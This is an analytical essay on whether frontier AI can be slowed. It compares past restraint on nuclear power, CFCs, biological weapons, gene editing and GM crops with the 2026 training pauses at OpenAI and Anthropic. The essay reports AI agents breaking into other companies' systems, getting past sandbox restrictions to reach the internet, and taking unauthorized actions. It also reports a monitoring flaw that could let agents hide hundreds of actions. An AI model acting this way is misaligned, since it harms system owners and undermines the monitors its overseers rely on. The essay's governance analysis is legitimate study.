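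Others pointed out that Google was not slowing down. A law would solve that problem within the United States, but it wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them. If Chinese developers did not wait, a six-month lead would be gone after two 90-day waits in which research stopped, or after about four in which older models continued the research.

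Amodei had already suggested an international limit in September. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he compared it to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and thought it was just at the edge of what was possible. Governments could count missile silos by satellite, but satellite images don't show which model wrote a piece of code. OpenAI has proposed monitoring results instead. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that the company published how its models' ability to predict text had improved during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and asked other developers to do the same. Limiting that improvement would avoid arguments about which work counts as safety research, but inspectors would still need access to unreleased models to check it.

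## Technologies that were slowed, stopped or redirected

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded the start-up Mechanize, argue in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that people always end up building whatever gives them an advantage. If they are right, a compulsory wait between generations of AI would only postpone the outcome. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these "will only delay the inevitable". They think the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for somebody else to bring it about.

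### The argument for inevitability

Barnett and colleagues argue that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope, for example, before people had learned to grind lenses. Once the earlier inventions exist, they argue, the next one follows quickly and often in several places. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for the telephone on the same day. AI seems to fit this pattern too. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

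Barnett and colleagues also compare civilisations that had no contact, and infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which different societies will find sooner or later. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, yet both irrigated their fields, laid out cities in grids, used currency and employed officials to collect taxes.

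Barnett and colleagues then try to explain the technologies that people did restrain. They argue that countries could give up nuclear power because coal and gas could replace it, but nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. Catholic monarchs failed to control the printing press, Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from foreigners, and the United States failed to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. They accept that human cloning looks like a real exception, but reply that it would take decades or centuries to give a country much advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation.

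AI, by contrast, could eventually do any task, so a country that refused it would soon fall behind. Countries also could not limit themselves to tools that assist people, because a cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms unattended.

The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize. The company's founders have an interest in persuading people that automation is coming anyway, but that doesn't make them wrong.

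### How often inventors repeat one another

Famous pairs of inventors show that simultaneous invention happens, but not how often. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that had measured its frequency. Structural biologists deposit their results in a shared database before they publish, so researchers can see when two teams have worked on the same protein. This had happened with 2.9% of proteins. A 1966 survey of scientists implies a similar rate.

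If someone drops an ordinary idea and each year there is a 2–3% chance that somebody else will publish it, the chance that nobody does within twenty years is 54–67%. Important ideas attract more people, though. If the yearly chance is 10%, which Clancy offers as an illustration, the chance that an idea stays undiscovered for twenty years falls to 12%.

Major inventions seem to have more than one inventor fairly often. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter examined about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970 and found that several people had worked on or at least described 105 of them, and that more than one had succeeded or come close for 72. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the law professor Mark Lemley makes a stronger claim, that almost all significant technologies have two or more independent inventors. Even on Potter's lower figures, somebody would probably have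 built large language models if OpenAI had never existed.

But Potter took his inventions from a list of technologies that changed history. A machine that ten people thought of and all decided not to build would not be on that list. His figures therefore provide a good deal of evidence about whether one inventor can replace another, but very little about whether inventors as a group ever decide not to build something useful.

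Simultaneous invention also doesn't show that inventions arrive as soon as they can. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses then killed about 300,000 Americans a year. GPT-4 came much sooner after its prerequisites were in place, but the main prerequisite was computing power, which companies had paid for. If they had bought fewer chips, GPT-4 would have become possible later.

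Researchers who lose contact with one another also start to work on different things. During the First World War, scientists on the two sides had little access to each other's journals, and the subjects of their papers grew less alike every year. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years before he found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy concludes that policy can do much to change the timing, order and details of technologies, though the major kinds will probably turn up eventually.

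### The same invention with a different use

The comparison between civilisations is weaker than it looks. People in ancient Mexico knew about the wheel. Archaeologists have found small wheeled figures of dogs, monkeys and jaguars there, probably made for rituals, according to the magazine Cabinet. But nobody there used wheels for transport, perhaps because they had no animals to pull carts and the land was rugged. The Inca ran an empire of millions of people without conventional writing, keeping records on knotted cords. Chinese printers had movable type about four centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but it changed Europe more, partly because European printers needed only a few dozen letters while Chinese printers needed thousands of characters.

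These examples show that an invention alone doesn't determine how people use it. They are poor evidence of free choice, however, since nobody in Mexico seems to have debated carts and rejected them. A determinist could attribute the different outcomes to animals and alphabets. Even so, anyone predicting what a society will do with AI would need to know a lot about that society as well as about AI.

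In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller agrees with Barnett and colleagues that technology largely shapes society, but thinks how change happens still matters. Keller argues that Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while hundreds of thousands of people died at India's independence. Keller therefore holds those who hasten automation responsible for giving people less time to prepare. In *Technocalvinism*, the entrepreneur Luke Drago rejects total determinism and argues that people can speed up some technologies relative to others.

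Single decisions can also matter enormously. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might have started a nuclear war. The incident is good evidence against the view that history as a whole follows a fixed course. It is weaker evidence against Barnett and colleagues' claim about which technologies people develop, because nuclear missiles existed whatever Petrov did.

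In the examples of failed control, governments tried to keep a technology from others while using it themselves, which gave the others a strong reason to get it. Britain wanted to keep industrial machinery to itself, the American government used strong encryption, and the Catholic monarchs used printing presses. An agreement under which everybody gives up the same technology may also fail, but these cases are not evidence that it will.

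Barnett and colleagues limit their claim to technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". That makes the claim more plausible but leaves few cases to test it on. Nuclear weapons are the best test, and their record is mixed. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas writes that countries considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Many of those countries could rely on an ally's bomb, so perhaps they had a substitute, but that would mean an alliance can sometimes remove the need for a weapon that has no technical substitute.

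### Valuable technologies that people left alone

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) argues that people quite often develop or use technologies much more slowly than they could, because of concerns about safety or ethics. Her examples include genetically modified food, fracking, human cloning and much medical research. For example, from the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. She concludes that the economic forces behind technology are "feebler than commonly thought".

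Her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, looked for "resisted temptations", which their *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines as cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Their *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises three cases: nuclear power, geoengineering and testing covid vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers. Geoengineering, or cooling the planet by methods such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, might cost $1–10 billion a year and prevent $1–10 trillion of damage. Deliberately infecting volunteers could have allowed researchers to test the vaccines sooner, but nobody did this until other trials had led to the approval of several vaccines.

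Most of these large sums would not have gone to the people who held back. A cooler planet benefits everyone, so no company could charge for it. Pfizer might not have sold many more doses by finishing its trials a month earlier. AI Impacts regards this weak incentive as the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation. The same doubt applies to Grace's vaccine example, because most deaths from strep A are in poor countries, where a manufacturer would earn little.

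### Five attempts at restraint

Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after the accident at Chernobyl, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990. In 2011, soon after the accident at Fukushima, Italians voted against bringing nuclear power back, and Germany decided to close its reactors. The last three shut in April 2023. The United States never banned nuclear power, but according to AI Impacts its safety rules made reactors about ten times as expensive to build. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that such decisions cost some countries billions of dollars and caused thousands of deaths a year, in part because people burned coal instead.

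It was easy to check whether a country was building nuclear power stations, since they take years to build and nobody can hide them. Restraint also reinforced itself, because companies that built fewer reactors stopped learning how to make them cheaply. Until about 1970, reactors had become cheaper as companies built more of them. Countries' refusals of nuclear power may not be permanent, though. In 2025 Belgium repealed its plan to phase it out, and Italy's government proposed a law to bring it back.

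Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cooled refrigerators and propelled hairspray, and they were cheap, did not burn and were hardly poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks harmful ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts in CFC production. Later amendments required rich countries to end production almost completely by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. Every country has since joined the protocol.

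DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had opposed regulation but promised in 1988 to stop making them, and it could sell replacements. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and rich members paid poorer ones to change over. Governments report their countries' production, and scientists can check the reports by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. People could still use refrigerators throughout, so the treaty redirected the industry with little loss to its customers.

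Biological weapons are a much less successful case. The United States had been developing them since the Second World War, but President Richard Nixon ended the programme in 1969. American officials thought a country with nuclear weapons had little need for biological ones, and that research on germ weapons might help poorer enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans states from developing or keeping them, but it has no inspectors.

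The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. The treaty gave other countries no way to check whether the Soviet Union was complying. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992. The Soviet Union never held back from developing biological weapons, whereas the United States, as far as outsiders can tell, has done so for more than fifty years.

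Heritable gene editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that any resulting child can pass on. It might let some couples avoid passing on a disease, and parents might one day use it to choose other traits. Most countries with rules on the subject prohibit it, and none expressly allows it. Grace points out that countries hold back without any explicit agreement, even though it could make them more competitive.

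In 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, to protect them from HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The case shows that governments can punish the practice, but they found out largely because he wanted to be famous for it. A clinic that kept quiet might have escaped notice. The restraint on heritable editing is also recent, since the method he used dates only from 2012, and in 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether such editing could be made safe.

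Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops came from public opposition more than from any accident. The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops in 1998. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, and approvals resumed in 2004, but European farmers still grew very few of these crops. Since 2015 each member state has been able to ban growing them, and more than half have done so. As a result, seed companies have lost customers, and European farmers have missed the chance to use seeds that resist insects or weedkillers.

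Inspectors can enforce the EU's restrictions on growing genetically modified crops by testing the DNA of a leaf. But Europeans still use the crops they refused to grow, because the EU imports millions of tonnes of genetically modified soya to feed its animals. The restrictions have lasted more than 25 years. They may soon loosen, since EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 to relax the rules for many crops made with newer gene-editing methods.

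### Where frontier AI fits

| | Military value | Profit | Producers | Detection | Substitutes | Visible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Low for electricity | Uncertain | Few | Easy | Coal, gas, renewables | Chernobyl, Fukushima |
| CFCs | Low | Moderate | Few | Fairly easy, from air samples | Other chemicals | Hole in the ozone layer |
| Biological weapons | Disputed | None | A few states | Very hard | Nuclear weapons | Little direct experience |
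| Heritable gene editing | None soon | Small so far | Potentially many clinics | Hard | Embryo screening for most couples | One condemned experiment |
| Modified crops in Europe | None | High for seed companies | Few seed companies, many farmers | Easy | Ordinary seed, imports | No established harm to health |
| Frontier AI | High, but how high is disputed | High revenue, uncertain profit | Few at present | Disputed | Disputed | Some, with its extent disputed |

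AI is more attractive to armies than any other technology in the table, except perhaps biological weapons to the Soviet Union. It is less clear how much of its military value depends on having the latest general model. A model from last year may be good enough to plan supplies or sort satellite pictures. If so, a government could accept a limit on new models without giving up much of what its generals want.

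Profit also makes AI harder to restrain. A developer can charge its customers directly, whereas nobody could charge the whole world for cooling the planet, and AI Impacts expected in 2023 that companies would find it easier to capture the value of AI than of nuclear power. Grace objects that an AI that destroyed its makers would be worth nothing to them, so if they believed this was likely, they would have no reason to build it. Part of the apparent disagreement about profit is therefore a disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

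The small number of producers is more encouraging. Only a few companies train frontier models, just as a few made most of the world's CFCs. More companies could train frontier models if training becomes cheaper.

Detection is harder to judge. AI Impacts notes that anyone can see a nuclear power station going up, but a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Very large training runs should be easier to find than an edited embryo because they need so much electricity and equipment, but inspectors would struggle to spot better algorithms.

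Barnett and colleagues expect bans to fail because they think full automation has no substitute. But people who are asked to give up the next model still have the current one and the staff who do the work now. A hospital that waits two years for a better diagnostic system is more like a country without nuclear power, which can get electricity from other sources, than a country without an army, which has no comparable substitute. This comparison weakens as the wait gets longer and the missing models get better.

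AI has already caused harm, but no single event has changed public opinion as Chernobyl did. Europe's restrictions on crops show that people can act without such an event, and no one can be sure how they would respond if one happened. AI Impacts observes that Chernobyl was a strong argument for safer reactors, but much of the public took it as a reason to have no reactors.

Agreements also differ in how much cheating they can withstand. The illegal CFC-11 emissions were a setback for the ozone layer, but a few factories could not undo the work of the treaty. One hidden biological weapons programme, however, might cause a catastrophe. AI Impacts thinks powerful AI could resemble biological weapons in this respect, and that restraining it only as successfully as nuclear power would then not be enough. People who think AI's dangers grow gradually with use would be satisfied with much less.

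None of the five technologies combined high military value with high profit, and AI probably does. Maas adds in Verfassungsblog that states and companies found it easier to abandon projects that had a single owner and earned nothing until they were finished, whereas AI has many owners and earns money at every stage. This makes AI look harder to halt completely than any of the five. But in most of these cases people got what they wanted, such as electricity, refrigerated food or a healthy child, by other means. Limits on particular uses of AI or ways of training it would have better precedents than a limit on capability in general.

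### Forgotten refusals and temporary ones

People remember the weapons that armies used better than those that were never built. Maas lists many technologies that were never built, including nuclear-powered aircraft, weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust, and a Soviet national computer network. He also argues that when a government drops a project, historians may later assume that it could never have worked, and so fail to count it as a technology that somebody chose not to build.

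Critics can just as easily make the opposite mistake of counting every abandoned project as restraint, which makes restraint seem much more common than it was. Maas includes electric cars, which had a good share of the American market around 1900, and attributes their decline to a view of petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. But the short range of electric cars at the time is enough to explain why people who wanted to tour bought something else. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous and expensive, and long-range missiles made them largely unnecessary.

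Barnett and colleagues picked controls that failed, and AI Impacts set out to find tempting technologies that people resisted, so neither collection can show how often attempts to stop a technology succeed. A fairer test would start from a particular year, such as 1970, list every technology that a substantial group then wanted to stop, and follow each one to the present.

A ban's survival for twenty years is only weak evidence that it will last forever. A ban with a 3% chance of collapsing each year still has a 54% chance of lasting that long, though at 10% a year the chance falls to 12%. Barnett and colleagues are therefore right that twenty years without human cloning can't show that the restraint is permanent, although they do make it unlikely that the restraint is very fragile.

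But they treat a delay as though it hardly mattered, which Grace thinks is a common mistake. She complains that people talk as if something that can't be stopped forever can't be stopped even for a while. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met the following February at Asilomar in California, agreed on precautions and let most of the work resume. The pause didn't end genetic engineering, but it gave the biologists the time they wanted to work out safety rules.

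## The attempts to slow frontier AI in 2026

Unlike the biologists at Asilomar, the companies that tried to slow frontier AI in 2026 had shareholders and customers, so their attempts are a short but useful test of the structural and choice-driven explanations.

If the structural explanation is right, companies can pause only part of their work, and only briefly, and rivals use the time to get ahead. If the choice-driven explanation is right, leaders who decide to slow down can do so, and others follow. A two-week pause fits both, since a leader may choose to stop for just two weeks. A company that slowed down without an accident forcing it to, or that stayed slow while rivals released better models, would be better evidence for choice. Better evidence for structure would be a company that wanted to stay slow but sped up again because it was losing customers or investors.

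### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had more than 1,200 signatures by 29 July (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and later reached 1,386. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research. They wanted the option to slow down, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

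Several signatories were in charge of the work they were worried about, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. If such people believe they cannot slow down alone, that supports the structural explanation. But an executive who would rather not slow down also has a reason to blame competitors. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote in a comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which leaves open whether a company could stop if it wanted to.

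John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter partly to help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. This could help in an assurance game, but signing a letter requires little of the signer, so it should raise companies' confidence in one another only slightly. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

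### The summer pauses

OpenAI had already stopped some of its work by then. In July its AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI found that agents had also compromised its own research systems, and it temporarily shut down a service that its training depended on.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and restarted it on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated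 that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored.

Some of this work was overdue. OpenAI said it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads" before the incident. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that closely monitoring agents' logs was elementary. A company that pauses to add overdue safeguards may not be willing to slow down for the sake of caution.

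On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its next model, Astra, because early tests suggested that it might be dangerously good at hacking. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing that researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. But computing for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

These percentages imply that the total fell by only about 2%. If Astra-class work had been using 100 chips, it lost about 59 and other work gained about 50. Those 50 chips were a 17.2% rise for the other work, so it must have started with about 293. The total therefore fell from about 393 chips to 384.

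So OpenAI's own researchers filled most of the gap within a week, before any rival could. The restriction may still have been worthwhile, because it was meant to keep one potentially dangerous model inside more secure systems. But a government that wanted to slow AI by restricting particular models could expect companies to move their chips to other models. The July shutdown, which affected a shared service, caused what OpenAI called a "sharp decline" in reinforcement learning. A broad stop therefore seems to slow a company more than a narrow one. However, OpenAI's figures cover only one kind of training, and the same number of chips may produce more progress in one project than in another.

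OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company built it with its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips. The restrictions may have delayed the release, but Astra came out less than four weeks after OpenAI imposed them.

On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic described its own pauses, which followed tests in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. According to OODA Loop, most reinforcement learning had resumed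 by the end of August, but some high-risk training tasks were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

Stopping outside evaluations does not slow the growth of AI capabilities, and it leaves outsiders knowing less about the models. Moving staff to other work may have had more effect. Starting in early April, Anthropic moved many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy. According to Gizmodo, the company said this work took priority over research "where necessary".

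### Amodei's call and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for a slower pace across the industry. He wrote that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not want to halt training.

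He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that time could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so researchers could not have learned much from them about how later models might go wrong. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. If slowing down gave researchers even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, he wrote, they could greatly reduce the danger.

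Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because agreements between rivals to hold back products can violate competition law.

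The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, saw no need for the whole industry to slow down, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Altman's promise shows that one company will sometimes follow another, but admitting evaluators does not necessarily slow a company down much.

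In his November essay, Amodei described how he tries to get other companies to adopt Anthropic's safety practices. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He wrote that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates mention safety because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The method also seems better suited to spreading a testing procedure than to getting companies to slow down, because an engineer who wants to work on the best model may prefer a company that has not slowed down.

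### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run, and on 25 September it announced that it was pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* adds that the company would not resume training the model involved. This pause was much broader than the one in August. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

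OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. During the pause, teams of agents had tried to escape from its restricted systems and found flaws, which the company then fixed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* uses OpenAI's figure of 11 days, which counts from 20 September, when the company stopped only one run. The wider pause lasted six days from its announcement.

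*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October. For three weeks, people who relied on its announcements would have thought training was still paused. The day before the disclosure, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

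OpenAI also shelved the October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). Holding back a finished model probably costs more than delaying an experiment, since the company has already paid to train it. But customers would not want an agent that exceeds its instructions either, so a chief executive who cared only about profit might have made the same decision.

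### A voluntary accord and no speed limit

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies accepted internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor might find that a company had broken its own rules, but these measures do not limit how quickly it develops its next model.

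No federal law slowing AI development had followed by 30 November, when Amodei offered only "an early outline" of what one might contain. Some states had rules before these pauses. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

### Anthropic's delay and Google's new models

Amodei also announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

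This pause is better evidence for choice than the earlier ones, because no accident forced the company to stop. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's share prospectus had already mentioned, on 26 October, a delay of "more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft. The weights are the values a model learns in training, and a thief who copied them would have the product. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

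Anthropic continued to release products in the meantime. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's agent reached the internet, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Holding back a release doesn't stop the developer from using the model itself.

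Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

Anthropic's delay did not give Google its lead on 18 November, because training planned to start in November could not have produced a finished model by then. Anthropic could lose customers because of the delay only later in 2027, when its next model arrives at least six weeks later than it might have. Evidence that rivals took advantage of the delay could include a decision by Google to train sooner, or customers leaving because Claude was late.

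Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement. The rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay, because the prospectus had already disclosed it and index funds had to buy the shares that day.

### The statements of 30 November

Amodei wanted a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. It would also impose the wait between generations of models and block the training or release of models that passed certain levels of capability without corresponding improvements in safety. He wrote that Anthropic "would stop" if it ever came to believe AI could not be built safely.

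Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal a few hours later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it was far beyond human understanding. It therefore called for limits on how far AI could surpass people, and these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. At the first, this would mainly mean showing that people could still monitor what a model was doing.

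They proposed to measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower number is better. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies because their models divide text into different pieces. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded this problem, and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer that reached the perplexity limit could still make its model more capable in other ways.

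Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They relied on common standards among developers, while Amodei wanted a law. But they described the problem clearly when they wrote that OpenAI had paused in September "at a real competitive cost" without knowing whether other companies were equally careful.

### What the critics said

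Before any of these pauses, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had questioned the motives of people who warn about AI. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning an attempt to get the rules written to suit the company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Clark and Amodei were sincere. But a sincere company can still benefit from a rule that keeps competitors out, so the details of the rule matter more than the motive. A wait imposed on frontier models would spare most start-ups, whereas mandatory audits of every model would burden them more than Anthropic, which can more easily afford the audits.

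Trump objected to slowing down at all. In September he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China "by a lot" and intended to keep its lead. That week he had agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, so he was willing to cooperate on safety but not on pace. His refusal matters because the second and third steps of Amodei's plan need government support. His argument is less convincing against short pauses, since a country with a large lead risks the least by pausing.

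Chinese officials could also reasonably see the plan as a Cold War tactic by the United States to slow its rival in the name of safety. Amodei wants talks with China, but he also wants to keep American controls on chip exports, and he writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Chinese developers would probably want the export controls to be open to negotiation before they agreed to a common pace.

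Other critics thought the companies had done too little. Mowshowitz calls even the safety standard that Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate", and argues that the company encourages others to race to build superintelligence by doing so itself. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. Amodei's main objection to a pause is that authoritarian states might get ahead, which would not apply if those states paused too.

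The pauses were small compared with the increase in the speed of development. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025. Even if all improvement stopped for six weeks, a year at that speed would still bring nearly 1.8 times as much progress as a year at the earlier speed. Anthropic would have to stop for about half of every year to return to its earlier pace.

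### How the predictions did

The structural explanation correctly predicted that the pauses would be short and partial. OpenAI paused for two weeks and later for at most eleven days, while Anthropic paused for several weeks and later for at least six weeks. None of the pauses came close to the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. At OpenAI, other projects quickly took over most of the chips that Astra could no longer use.

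No company reported that it had ended a pause sooner than it wanted because rivals were overtaking it. OpenAI said it resumed in October because it had fixed its security, and Anthropic chose a six-week delay without saying that investors would not allow twelve. They may not have wanted to stop for longer. Pauses of a few weeks don't show how much pressure a company would face after six months, when customers could see that its models were worse.

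The prediction that others would follow was less well supported. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, but both companies' summer pauses and OpenAI's September pause came after incidents with their own models. The dates of the pauses do little to show whether one company was copying the other. Google kept releasing models, though it could have delayed a release without announcing it.

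The companies supplied nearly all of this evidence. Outsiders never saw Anthropic's original training schedule, so they cannot check whether the company planned to start in November. OpenAI did not say how much money or progress it lost in September. Each company also had reasons to describe a pause as damaging to its business, because doing so made the company look responsible and strengthened its case for rules that bind its rivals. An auditor who received every developer's training plans in advance could at least compare the planned dates with the actual ones.

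## Whether the course is set by structure or by choice

Executives who doubt that a pause would achieve anything often say that if their company doesn't build the next model, someone else will. If they are right, who runs the company hardly matters, and the explanation for AI's course is structural. But the argument holds only if a rival is able and willing to build the model, and is close enough behind that the delay wouldn't matter. The rival's version must also be no better than the company's own, since otherwise stopping would be an improvement.

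### The weapons scientist and his replacement

The philosopher Jonathan Glover studied arguments of this kind in a 1975 paper, later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). In his main example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical weapons. He admits it would be better if nobody did the work, but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job if he didn't. Glover thought this argument was hard to answer for anyone who judges actions by their results, although a hired killer could make the same argument.

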